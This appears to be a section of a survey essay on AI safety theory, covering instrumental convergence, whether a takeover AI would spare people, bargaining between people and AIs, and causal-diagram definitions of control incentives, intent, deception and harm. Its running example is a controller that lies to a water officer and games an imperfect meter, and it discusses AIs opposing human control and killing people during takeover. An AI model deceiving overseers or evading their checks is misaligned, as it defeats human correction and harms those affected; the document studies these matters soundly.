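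In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow lets the agent care about how it gets a result as well as about the result, so a controller could want to finish its jobs without touching the farms' water. He assumes that the agent's desires are random, with no outcome more likely to appeal to it than any other. If such an agent makes a single choice between any two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. The controller would then be as likely to take the farms' water as to leave it, as long as no later choices depended on that one.

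Some of the convergence remains if one choice leads to others. In the example with three projects, each is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, so it still takes the water two times in three. Besides this bias toward keeping options open, Gallow finds biases toward keeping one's present desires and leaving less to chance. He finds no general bias toward resources or survival. For example, suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices.

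Getting rid of people might not give an AI more choices, since other agents keep forcing new decisions on it. In an online discussion of a draft called *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow added that there are more power-seeking plans than other plans, which makes a random agent more likely to choose them, but that they also leave more to chance, which makes it less likely to pick one. He doesn't know which effect is stronger.

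*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) returns to agents that care only about final outcomes, but drops several of Turner and colleagues' other assumptions. Tarsney's agents can face any finite series of choices and chance events, and their goals needn't be sums of rewards collected along the way. He measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to the possible outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If that position extends what the agent can do in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small loss or risk to get there.

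Most real choices mean giving up some abilities to gain others, and these choices can be impossible to predict without knowing more about the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to 1 in 4, with the rest at 1 in 12 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the first position, because it can rule the disaster out. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, where its chance is 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will do.

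He thinks the prediction is more reliable for an AI with a good chance of near-total power. Such power would let the AI bring about almost any outcome, so nearly every agent would want it unless the agent was already well off or would lose too much by trying. In a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals and risks, the thesis may be little help in predicting what an AI will do. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad argues that his objection that an agent can have other goals also applies to power.

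An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by suggesting it. Each has complete power over the pizza. They would have to compete for that power only if they wanted different toppings and wouldn't give way. The farms and the data center do have to compete, because both want the same water.

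### What it would cost to spare people

An AI could want almost all resources and still leave people alone, if sparing them took few resources and it cared about them slightly. Christiano argues in a comment that the AI would give up very little. He guesses that killing everyone would gain a powerful AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay, because the AI would have to keep Earth livable while it expanded into space, and he thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year. If an AI expected to use its resources for ten billion years, a month would be about one part in 120 billion of that time.

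Christiano estimates that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on many other things they care about only a little. He therefore thinks that even a very weak preference for or against human survival would matter more to an AI's decision than the resources it could get by killing people. He also sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would lack such a preference, since the process that forms its preferences is likely to be messy.

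The estimate depends heavily on the AI's patience. If an AI valued each year 10 percent less than the year before, it would lose nearly 1 percent of everything it cared about by waiting a month. That is around a billion times the patient AI's loss, and a very weak preference for keeping people alive would no longer outweigh it.

Christiano thinks an AI might kill people anyway out of impatience or, more likely, because of conflict with other AIs. A head start of a few days could decide which of two rival AIs gets most of the resources, even though it would hardly matter to a civilization as a whole. A fairly weak AI might also kill many people while taking over, either to carry out threats or because it had no other way to make sure they wouldn't interfere. He considers all of these more likely than an AI that cares nothing about people and kills them for their resources. He estimates about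 a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths.

Soares answers that he meant only to explain what a completely indifferent AI would do. He doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. But if AI progress is as fast as he expects, the delay from sparing people would probably be shorter too. Christiano suggests it would be hours or days on such a view, so the AI would give up even less by sparing them.

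They disagree mainly about what slight concern would lead to. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling people, but he expects it to build an improved copy of humanity instead of keeping the original. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more examples of what such an AI might do. It might edit people to suit its tastes, much as conservationists might remove deadly mosquitoes from nature. It might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for the end of humanity. Or it might decide that all animals count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

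The supplement presents these as illustrations, not predictions. They don't show that failure is likely, but they do show that concern for people can go wrong in ways that Christiano's calculation leaves out. The calculation is a strong reply to the claim that an AI would kill people just for their atoms, but much weaker support for the hope that people would live as they wished. Slight concern could even lead to more opposition than indifference would, because an AI that wanted to improve people would have to overcome their objections, while an indifferent one would have no reason to change them.

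### Bargaining instead of fighting

If people and an AI want the same resources, both might do better by dividing them than by fighting. Suppose the controller and a town both want the farms' 40 units of water. In a fight, the controller would have a 60 percent chance of getting all 40, and each side would lose the equivalent of 5 units in damage. The controller can expect 0.6 × 40 − 5 = 19 units from fighting, and the town can expect 0.4 × 40 − 5 = 11. Any deal that gives the controller between 19 and 29 units, and the town the rest, is better for both than fighting.

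They may still fight if one side knows something that the other doesn't. If the town thinks the controller has only a 30 percent chance of winning, it expects 23 units from a fight and will offer at most 17. The controller wants at least 19, so there is no deal. It could tell the town how strong it is, but a weak controller would have a reason to make the same claim. It could prove its strength by demonstrating a flaw in the town's valve, but then the town would fix the flaw.

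A deal can also fail because neither side can trust the other to keep it. Suppose both know that by next year the controller would win 90 percent of the time. It will then accept no less than 0.9 × 40 − 5 = 31 units, leaving the town at most 9. The town can expect 11 if it fights now, so it does better to fight. The controller could promise to take only 25 units forever, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

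Political scientists developed this kind of reasoning to explain wars between states. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) applies it to people and AIs of roughly human ability. In the paper's main model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by people could mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

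| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. So even if neither side is hostile, both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked.

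The result depends on how the payoffs compare. If a one-sided attack brought only 2,500, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent, and peace could last as long as each trusted the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

They argue that a contract not to attack wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much either, since it already expects people to shut it down. Giving it a right not to be deleted would make obeying people more attractive, but that isn't a reliable solution. In the model, the AI will obey only if it gets more than 1,000, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. That is possible when there are 5,000 to divide,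 but not when there are 3,999. People might also take the right back later, especially if they expected the AI to become stronger.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, sue for damages and make enforceable contracts. An AI might develop a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Each exchange would be small enough for a court to enforce and would leave both sides better off. An attack would end all future exchanges, and Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run value of trade to outweigh what either side could seize.

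Whether competition over resources leads to conflict depends on how long each side expects trade to continue. Suppose an AI can gain 3 from each exchange, or 5,000 from a single attack. If there is a 0.05 percent chance after each exchange that trade will end, the AI can expect 2,000 exchanges worth 6,000, so it gains more by trading. If the chance is 0.1 percent, it can expect only 1,000 exchanges worth 3,000, so it gains more by attacking.

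Soares objects to relying on trade because he expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can turn their atoms into a better trading partner. He gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car. Many of those left are alive because people like them. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may have something to sell even to AIs that do everything better, because an AI's own time may be too valuable to spend on some tasks.

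That reply shows that an AI could gain more by trading with people than by ignoring them, but it doesn't show that the AI would gain more by trading than by taking what they have. Suppose the farmers inspect the controller's pumps, which saves it enough computing time for 10,000 jobs a season. Hiring them is then better for the controller than leaving them alone. But their crops need 40 units of water, which would cool the computers for 40,000 jobs. If nobody could stop it, the controller would finish 30,000 more jobs by taking the water and doing without the inspections than by hiring the farmers.

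Trade could also make the AI stronger. If it were paid in computing time, each contract would make it more capable in a later fight, so people might again have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think the gains from trade can outweigh that reason, though they say these rights wouldn't prevent every conflict.

### When people no longer affect the outcome

An AI has a reason to fight people or bargain with them only if they can affect what it gets. Salib and Goldstein model the wide range of systems between those that people can reliably control and those so strong that they neither need anything from people nor fear them. The controller in the earlier example follows the same pattern. It has 100 jobs to do and gives up 5 of them if it acts against the people who might stop it.

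| Controller | Chance that people stop it if it leaves them alone | Chance that people stop it if it acts against them | Jobs if it leaves them alone | Jobs if it acts against them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 50% | 90% | 50 | 9.5 |
| Moderately strong | 50% | 20% | 50 | 76 |
| Very strong | 1% | 0% | 99 | 95 |

The weak controller leaves people alone because acting against them would probably fail, and the very strong one does so because they hardly matter. Only the moderately strong controller opposes them, although all three have the same goal and care equally little about people.

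A very strong AI might not return to indifference, because acting against people would probably also become easier as it grew stronger. If acting against people meant giving up half a job instead of five, the very strong controller would finish 99.5 jobs by doing so, slightly more than the 99 it would finish otherwise. Soares seems to expect something like this, since he thinks killing people would be an easy way to prevent a rival AI. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could keep its chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That protection might involve opposing people, for example by keeping them from building a rival, but it could leave them alive.

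Unless an AI gained power very suddenly, it would probably be moderately strong before it was very strong. The danger of opposition might therefore be greatest while people still had some control and the AI had the most to gain by ending it. If the AI ended that control, it might have no further reason to deceive anyone. A controller that no longer had to worry about the officer's valve could go back to reporting the true water level, as in version A. The officer would be wrong to take its honesty as a sign that it cared about the farms.

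## Causal diagrams that separate means from side effects

Strategic Bomber would drop the same bombs if the school were empty, and the controller in version A would pump the same water if nobody farmed nearby. Claims like these distinguish a means from a side effect, but people can easily disagree about them because they describe things that never happen. People who accept the same causal model can settle them by calculation. Researchers, many of them at DeepMind and Oxford, have used such models to define when an agent affects something as a means to its goal, and when it affects something at all.

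### Asking a model what would have happened

A structural causal model is a list of variables, with a rule for computing each one from the variables that directly affect it. Extra inputs to these rules, with their own probabilities, represent chance and anything else the model leaves out.

A simplified version B needs only four variables: the controller's draw, its report to the water officer, the number of jobs, and the harvest. At the start of the season, the controller chooses a low draw of 60 units of water or a high draw of 100, and reports either "low" or "high". If the report is "high", the officer closes the valve for the whole season, so the controller gains nothing by honestly reporting a high draw. In the original version B, the officer waited until the level fell to 40, so an honest controller still completed 60,000 jobs. In the simplified version, the harvest fails only if the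 controller draws 100 units and the valve stays open.

| Draw | Report | Valve | Jobs (thousands) | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low | Open | 60 | Comes in |
| Low | High | Closed | 0 | Comes in |
| High | High | Closed | 0 | Comes in |
| High | Low | Open | 100 | Fails |

The controller does best with a high draw and a false report.

A causal influence diagram is a picture of such a problem. It has a rectangle for the agent's decision, a diamond for its utility (here the number of jobs), and a plain node for everything else. An arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. The reservoir has five arrows:

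- from the controller's choice to the valve, the jobs and the harvest
- from the valve to the jobs and the harvest

The diagram has no arrow from the harvest to the jobs. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that the assumptions in a causal diagram are in its missing arrows. A missing arrow rules out an effect, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be tiny.

An intervention sets a variable directly, replacing that variable's usual rule and leaving the other rules unchanged. If a vandal welds the valve shut, the jobs drop to zero, but the controller's report does not change. Seeing a closed valve is different from forcing it closed, because without a vandal, a closed valve means that the report was "high".

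A nested counterfactual is a what-if inside another what-if. For example, how many jobs would the controller complete if it drew 100 units and lied, but the officer did whatever they would have done on hearing the truth? The officer would have closed the valve, so the answer is none. This combination could not occur in an actual season, but the rules still determine how many jobs would be completed.

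### Influence as a means

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used nested counterfactuals to define an instrumental control incentive. An agent has one on a variable X if, whichever optimal policy it follows, there is some alternative decision d for which

E[U(X(d)) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

U is the agent's utility, and o is what the agent observes before it decides. X(d) is the value X would take if the agent chose d. U(X(d)) is the utility the agent would get if X took that value while everything else followed from the agent's actual choice. E is the average over chance.

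Everitt, Fox and colleagues give a more intuitive version in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The agent has a control incentive on X if the first copy affects its utility. Statisticians use the same quantity, the natural indirect effect, to estimate, for example, how much of a drug's benefit comes from lowering blood pressure.

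In the reservoir example, the controller actually draws 100 units and lies, which earns 100. Let d be drawing 100 units and telling the truth. For the valve, X(d) is "closed". With the valve closed and everything else as it was, the controller would complete no jobs and earn 0 instead of 100, so it has a control incentive on the officer's decision.

Under the same d, the harvest would have come in, because the officer would have saved the crops. But the number of jobs completed doesn't depend on the harvest, so the controller still completes 100. The other two alternatives give the same result. The controller therefore has no control incentive on the harvest, even though the harvest fails whenever the controller makes the choice that is best for itself.

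Everitt and colleagues also prove that an analyst can often work from the diagram without doing the arithmetic. A diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when it contains a path of arrows from the decision through X to utility. Without such a path, no choice of numbers will produce the incentive, but a path only guarantees that some choice will.

Version A has the same diagram without the two arrows that leave the valve. The officer files the report but can't affect the supply, so no path leads from the officer to the jobs or the harvest. This removes any control incentive on what the officer does. The harvest fails as a side effect in both versions.

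### Things an agent would like to control, and things it responds to

Agents can benefit from things they have no way to affect. Value of control, an older idea from decision analysis, is the extra utility an agent could get if someone let it choose the rule for a variable:

(best average utility when the agent also chooses the rule for X) − (best average utility as things are).

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) object to treating value of control as an incentive that shapes behavior. They write that a chess program would then always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. Similarly, if another 20 units of rain would let the controller complete 20,000 more jobs, rain has value of control for it. But the controller has no control incentive on rain, because it can't affect the weather.

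The valve example shows the reverse, because the controller already gets the full 100 by lying. It would gain nothing if the officer handed over the valve, so the value of control is zero. If the lie used up computing time worth 5,000 jobs, the valve would be worth 5,000 jobs to the controller. Value of control therefore measures what an agent could still gain from having control, which may be very little if it already manipulates people successfully.

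A response incentive concerns influence in the other direction, from the world to the agent. An agent has a response incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing that variable would sometimes change the agent's decision. Everitt and colleagues note that people may want an AI to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that it stops when they press it.

In other cases a response incentive is a warning sign. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their example, race affects which school a student attended and the school affects grades, while gender affects neither. An accurate predictor has to use the school, so it has a response incentive on race even though race is not one of its inputs. It has no response incentive on gender, so withholding gender would accomplish nothing. Withholding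 the school would remove the response incentive on race but would probably make the predictor less accurate.

Response incentives also affect how well the officer's second meter protects the farms. Suppose the meter works in half of all seasons, and when it works it shows the officer the true draw regardless of the report. If the controller can see whether the meter is working, it has a response incentive on the meter. It draws 60 units when the meter works and 100 when it doesn't, so the farms lose half their harvests. If the controller can't see whether the meter is working, it has no such incentive. Drawing 100 units is then worth 50 on average, because the officer catches it half the time, while drawing 60 is always worth 60. The controller therefore draws 60 units every season, and the farms keep all their harvests. This would hold as long as the meter worked more than 40 percent of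 the time.

### Counting side effects as well

A control incentive leaves out side effects by design, which is a problem for anyone trying to protect the farms. Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), adds a broader concept, the impact incentive. The chapter that defines it is also a paper written with Eric Langlois and others, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, which extends the 2021 work.

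An impact incentive depends on a baseline policy, π′, such as what an honest and modest controller would do. It also depends on a way of measuring the distance between two outcomes, δ, and a threshold, c. The agent has an incentive to impact a variable W if every optimal policy π satisfies

E[δ(W(π), W(π′))] > c,

where W(π) is the value of W when the agent follows π.

If the baseline is a low draw with a true report, the harvest succeeds under the baseline but fails under the controller's best choice. If we count that difference as 1 and set the threshold at, say, one half, the controller has an impact incentive on the harvest.

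More surprisingly, there is no impact incentive on the officer's decision about the valve relative to this baseline, although the control incentive is as strong as it could be. The officer leaves the valve open in both cases, in the baseline because the controller honestly reports a low draw and in the other because it lies, so the distance is zero. If the baseline were instead drawing 100 units and admitting it, the officer would have closed the valve in the baseline, and there would be an impact incentive.

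Carey describes impact incentives as covering everything with a control incentive, plus predictable side effects. That is right about what a diagram allows, since some baseline will always reveal the impact, but not about every baseline. An auditor who compared the officer's behavior with that of a colleague at a well-run data center would find nothing odd, because the lie is meant to make the officer behave normally.

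Each incentive requires a different pattern of arrows. For response incentives and value of control, the analyst first deletes the arrows from any observation that can't help the agent choose.

| Incentive on a variable X | What the diagram must contain |
| --- | --- |
| Instrumental control | A path from the decision through X to utility |
| Value of control | A path from X to utility |
| Response | A path from X to the decision |
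| Impact | A path from the decision to X, and a path from the decision to utility |

An impact incentive requires the second path because without it the agent's decision wouldn't affect its utility. Every policy would then be optimal, including the baseline, so the agent would have no reason to depart from the baseline.

A designer could protect the harvest by penalizing the controller for departing from the baseline. If the penalty for a failed harvest were 50 points, a high draw with a false report would score 100 − 50 = 50, less than the 60 for a low draw. The controller would take 60 units and the crops would survive. But the penalty adds an arrow from the harvest to utility, which completes a path from the decision to utility through the harvest. The controller therefore has a control incentive on the harvest that it didn't have before.

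Carey shows that penalties of this kind generally lead the agent to try to keep the protected variable near its baseline value. This explains why one agent pushed a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop someone from eating it. Sometimes people want an agent to keep things as they are. In Carey's example, a recommender system suppresses material from politically motivated posters so that they don't draw its users into extremism. This suppression would be less welcome if the users were changing their minds by themselves. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a set of tutorial slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), contrasts such penalties, under which an agent tries to avoid change, with objectives that amount to "Don't try to change".

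### A recommender system and its redesign

The standard example of the second kind of objective is rewarding a system for clicks on the posts it chooses to show a user. Its designers want it to suit each user's interests, but they don't want it to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, the choice of posts affects clicks directly and through the user's opinions after seeing the posts. The second path gives the system a control incentive on those opinions. For instance, an emotional user's clicks might be easier to predict, so the system could earn more reward by first showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

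Their redesign rewards the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The posts can still change the user's opinions, but the new opinions no longer affect the reward, so the control incentive on them disappears. The system keeps a control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it still has a reason to choose posts the user likes. Carey's later version rewards the clicks that the user would have given after seeing posts that changed nothing.

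A commenter on an online critique of the redesign gave an example where the redesign helps. The system shows five posts in order, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Each cat post has a 50 percent chance of a click. The first panda post has only a 40 percent chance, but anyone who clicks it becomes so fond of pandas that they click all the rest. Five cat posts get about 0.97 clicks on average, while five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so the original system shows pandas. The redesigned system leaves this new fondness out of its calculation and gives every panda post a 40 percent chance. That makes the expected total for pandas about 0.66 clicks, so it shows cats.

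The same commenter pointed out that if every available post changes people's opinions, the redesigned system will still change them. The redesign removes only the arrow from opinions to reward, so the arrow from posts to opinions remains in the diagram.

*Counterfactual control incentives*, the critique by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, argues that even targeted influence can survive a redesign meant to remove it. In their example, a game company's system picks opponents for new players and earns reward when the players buy equipment. A plain longsword and the gaudy Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom are equally good, but the gaudy one costs more. A newcomer who loses to someone carrying the gaudy sword concludes that it must be better and buys one. The redesign would reward the system for what newcomers would have bought if their ranking of the swords hadn't changed. This works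 if the opponents differ only in their swords, because the system no longer gains anything by picking opponents who carry the gaudy one.

The redesign can fail if a player's ranking changes together with something that still earns reward. For example, players who lose to an opponent with the gaudy sword might also learn their way around the shop. The system would then choose that opponent because of what players learn about the shop, and players would still end up with the same false belief about the sword. Armstrong and Gorman warn that a system can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating what the redesign was meant to protect.

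The redesign's inventors accepted in reply that an agent can still influence a variable that has no control incentive. They had already renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish it from control as a side effect. The change was sensible, but the limitation is significant, because users presumably care about their opinions and it may not matter much to them whether the system changed those opinions on purpose.

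Building the redesigned system is also difficult. Nobody can observe what a user would have clicked with opinions they no longer hold. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the prediction model on how each post does when users see it alone, but the commenter replied that showing each user only one post would leave very little data to learn from. Carey cites work that infers the missing opinions from gradual shifts in what users click, given certain assumptions. (The redesign belongs to a wider family, path-specific objectives, which the section "Attempts to define optimizing against a person" covers.)

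More recently, *MONA* (2025) used the path criterion to remove paths that run through later states. It proposes training an agent on the immediate reward for each action plus an overseer's approval of it, with no credit for later rewards. An ordinary learning agent has a control incentive on every later state its action can affect, so a controller could gain reward on Tuesday from a lie it told on Monday. *MONA* proves that an agent trained its way has a control incentive on the current state and the current rewards but on nothing later. A lie that raised only Tuesday's reward would earn the agent no credit unless the overseer approved of the lie, and the agent still has a control incentive on that approval.

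### What the diagrams leave open

A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not that it exists in a particular case or how strong it is. The diagram is the same whether an officer can make the controller lose a single job or everything. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strength of different incentives, and Carey considers it an open question how often possible incentives actually exist. The criteria are therefore more useful for ruling out incentives than for showing that they exist.

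The definition does give a measure of strength, which in the reservoir example is the difference between 100 and 0. But calculating it requires knowing the rules behind the arrows, which experiments may not reveal. To adapt an example of Carey's, suppose that 90 percent of watered lawns thrive and only 10 percent of unwatered ones do. One possible explanation is that 90 percent of lawns thrive only when watered and the other 10 percent thrive only when not watered. Another is that 80 percent need water, 10 percent thrive regardless and 10 percent die regardless. Both explanations fit any trial in which each lawn either gets water or doesn't. But they differ on how many of the watered lawns that thrived would have done so without water, which is none under the first and one in nine under the second. A control incentive depends on the same kind of fact, because it combines what an agent did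 with what would have happened if it had done something else.

All of the definitions describe agents that choose optimally, but real systems often don't. A controller may have an incentive to lie and still report honestly because it has never tried lying. Another may have learned to lie when the valve worked and keep lying after a repair crew has removed the valve, even though it no longer has any incentive to.

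The theorems also cover only one decision at a time. In Carey's example, an agent must open a two-digit lock with the code 99. If it enters 9 first, it has a control incentive on the second digit, but if it enters 8 first it doesn't, because nothing it does next will open the lock. An analyst can treat a series of decisions as one choice, as the reservoir example does with the draw and the report, but then can't tell which decision an incentive belongs to. The alternative is to study one decision and assume that everyone else keeps behaving as before. That assumption is weak if the officer is likely to respond to a missing harvest by buying another meter.

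Most importantly, the diagram has to be correct. Suppose that farmers who lose their crops sell their water rights to the data center. The harvest then affects future jobs, and what looked like a side effect may be a means. An analyst who didn't know about the water rights would leave out that arrow and wrongly clear the controller.

An analyst with the right numbers can still put an arrow in the wrong place. The number of jobs, in thousands, equals 100 minus the units of water left for the farms, so the analyst might draw an arrow from the farms' water to the jobs and conclude that depriving the farms is a means. Carey's thesis has a similar pair of diagrams, which give the same result for every choice the agent could make but imply different incentives. Intervening on the farms' water shows whether the arrow is correct. If a charity trucked 40 units of water to the farms, the controller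 would still complete 100,000 jobs, not the 60,000 that the mistaken diagram implies.

Some disagreements remain even when the arrows are accurate. Carey describes one, which he credits to Paul Christiano, involving a common type of learning system that estimates the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. In the reservoir example, such a controller would learn a table of scores from experience, in which a high draw with a false report scores 100. If the diagram treats the whole system as an agent seeking jobs, there is a path through the officer and a control incentive. If it treats only the part that reads the table as an agent, seeking the highest score, the choice leads straight to the score and the officer isn't on the path. The controller tells the same lie with the same effect under both diagrams. The first is probably the better guide for the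 officer, because it includes the reason the table contains those numbers, but the theory doesn't require using it.

Finally, a control incentive on someone's decision doesn't mean that the agent is working against that person. Suppose the controller can't lie because its reports come straight from a sealed gauge. Its best choice is now to draw 60 units, and the officer leaves the valve open. If the officer instead did what they would have done after a high draw, the controller would get 0 instead of 60. It therefore has a control incentive on the officer's decision, along the same path as the controller that lies. The controller limits its draw to keep the valve open, which is the effect the officer wants the valve to have.

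## Attempts to define optimizing against a person

After a winter of heavy snow, a controller wants 100 units of water before midsummer. The officer plans to close the valve, but the controller shows the officer accurate snow measurements that prove the reservoir will refill before the crops need it. The officer checks the measurements and leaves the valve open. This controller's control incentive on the officer's decision is exactly as large as that of the controller that lies, because it would have completed no jobs instead of 100,000 if it hadn't shown the officer the measurements.

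A definition of opposition therefore needs something more. Researchers have used causal models to define an agent's reasons for acting, its influence on people and the harm it does to them. They have also built models in which people have their own goals and beliefs.

### The reason for acting

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, count an outcome as intended if, roughly, the agent would not have acted as it did had its action made no difference to that outcome. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined the idea. Their test holds an outcome Y at the value that the agent's choice gives it, and then looks for another choice that would do at least as well:

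E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held at its value under π].

Here π is what the agent actually does, π̂ is an alternative, and U is the agent's utility. If the inequality holds, bringing about Y was the agent's reason for choosing π over π̂.

The table runs this test on the simplified reservoir, with jobs in thousands.

| Held fixed | Draw 100, report "low" | Draw 100, report "high" | Draw 60, report "low" |
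| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| The valve stays open | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| The harvest fails | 100 | 0 | 60 |

If the officer were certain to leave the valve open, the controller could admit to the high draw and still complete 100,000 jobs, so it would have no reason to lie. The controller therefore intended the officer to leave the valve open. If the harvest were certain to fail anyway, lying would still complete 40,000 more jobs than the next best choice, so the controller didn't intend the failure.

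The result depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. An analyst who compared the liar only with a controller that draws 60 units and says so would find that holding the valve open changes nothing, since 60 is still less than 100. The officer's decision would then seem to play no part in the controller's reasons. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give a similar example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is not working, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. They think the comparison should usually include the default action, and sometimes the action that society regards as moral. In the reservoir case, the comparison also has to include doing the same thing honestly.

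Agents often have several reasons for one act. In another of their examples, Louis plants a bomb because he gains from each of two deaths. He would still plant it if either victim were sure to die anyway, so testing one death at a time would suggest that he intended neither. Under the definition, the intended outcomes are therefore the smallest set that would make the act pointless if all of them were sure to happen anyway. A bystander's death is not in that set, because Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb once the two victims' deaths were certain.

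Ward and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the earlier definition, which could imply that an agent intends something it can't affect. Suppose a video app earns the most when a user falls asleep with it running, but it can't make anyone fall asleep. Under the earlier definition, the app intends that outcome because it is the best possible one. Under the new definition, an agent intends an outcome only in circumstances where it believes its choice makes the difference. If the valve jams open in one season out of ten, the controller doesn't intend the officer's inaction in that season.

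Neither version avoids Bennett's problem of victims who only need to seem dead. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will stop before killing five people only if it hits a man on a side track. Whoever diverts the trolley intends the man's death if the model uses one variable for both the hit and the death, but intends only the hit if it uses separate variables.

A more basic difficulty in defining opposition is that intention explains why a controller approached the officer, but not whether the controller defeated or convinced them. Ward and colleagues prove that an intended outcome must lie on a path from the agent's decision to its utility, which is also the criterion for a control incentive. The honest controller passes their test as easily as the liar does, since it wouldn't bother to collect snow measurements if the officer were certain to leave the valve open.

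### Deception, threats and harm

One obvious difference between the two controllers is that only one lies. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) distinguishes three ways one agent can steer another's decision. Persuasion supplies information, arguments or framings that the other agent takes into account. Deception supplies false information. Coercion changes what the options are worth to the other agent, through threats and penalties.

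Francis Rhys Ward and others gave a causal definition of deception in 2023. Roughly, an agent deceives someone if it intentionally causes them to believe something false that it doesn't believe itself. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that, because the definition requires intent, misleading someone by accident doesn't count as deception.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies the underlying test to a game much like the reservoir. A defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and an attacker sees only whether the defender defends or retreats. The defender does best by always defending, which makes it look strong even when it is weak. If the attacker were certain not to attack, a weak defender would retreat, honestly revealing its weakness. So it defends to prevent an attack, just as the controller reports a low draw to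 keep the valve open.

Deception covers only some kinds of opposition. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even if every disclosed fact is true. A controller might tell the officer that the reservoir refilled in nine of the last ten summers and leave out that hardly any snow fell this winter. It could also threaten the officer, or lock them out of the valve room, without telling them anything false.

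Another approach is to measure what an action does to people. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken some default action. Harm is the average of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80 percent survive. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent, so the survival rate is the same. But half of the patients it kills would have lived without it, so the second treatment harms 10 percent of patients while the first harms none. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on what happens, and not on what would have happened otherwise, will favor needlessly harmful actions after some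 change in the environment, even if the agent retrains.

One proposal is to subtract λ times the harm from the agent's score. An agent with a negative λ would give up some of the user's welfare to cause more harm, which comes close to hostility. An agent with a λ of zero is called harm-indifferent, although it may be working entirely for the user's benefit.

Harm doesn't distinguish opposition from side effects either. If the default is a draw of 60 units, the controllers in versions A and B harm the farmers equally. A controller that lies in a snowy year, when the reservoir would have refilled anyway, opposes the officer without harming the farmers.

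The amount of harm can also depend on what someone else was ready to do. If a second data center would have drained the reservoir if the first had not, the formula above gives zero. Richens and colleagues offer a more complex measure for such cases. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) is instead based on whether one action rather than another caused one outcome rather than another.

### Giving the person goals and beliefs

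In the diagrams so far, the officer is a rule that turns reports into valve positions. A multi-agent influence diagram gives the officer a decision and a utility of their own. An analyst can then represent the officer as wanting the harvest to succeed and work out what they would do with better information.

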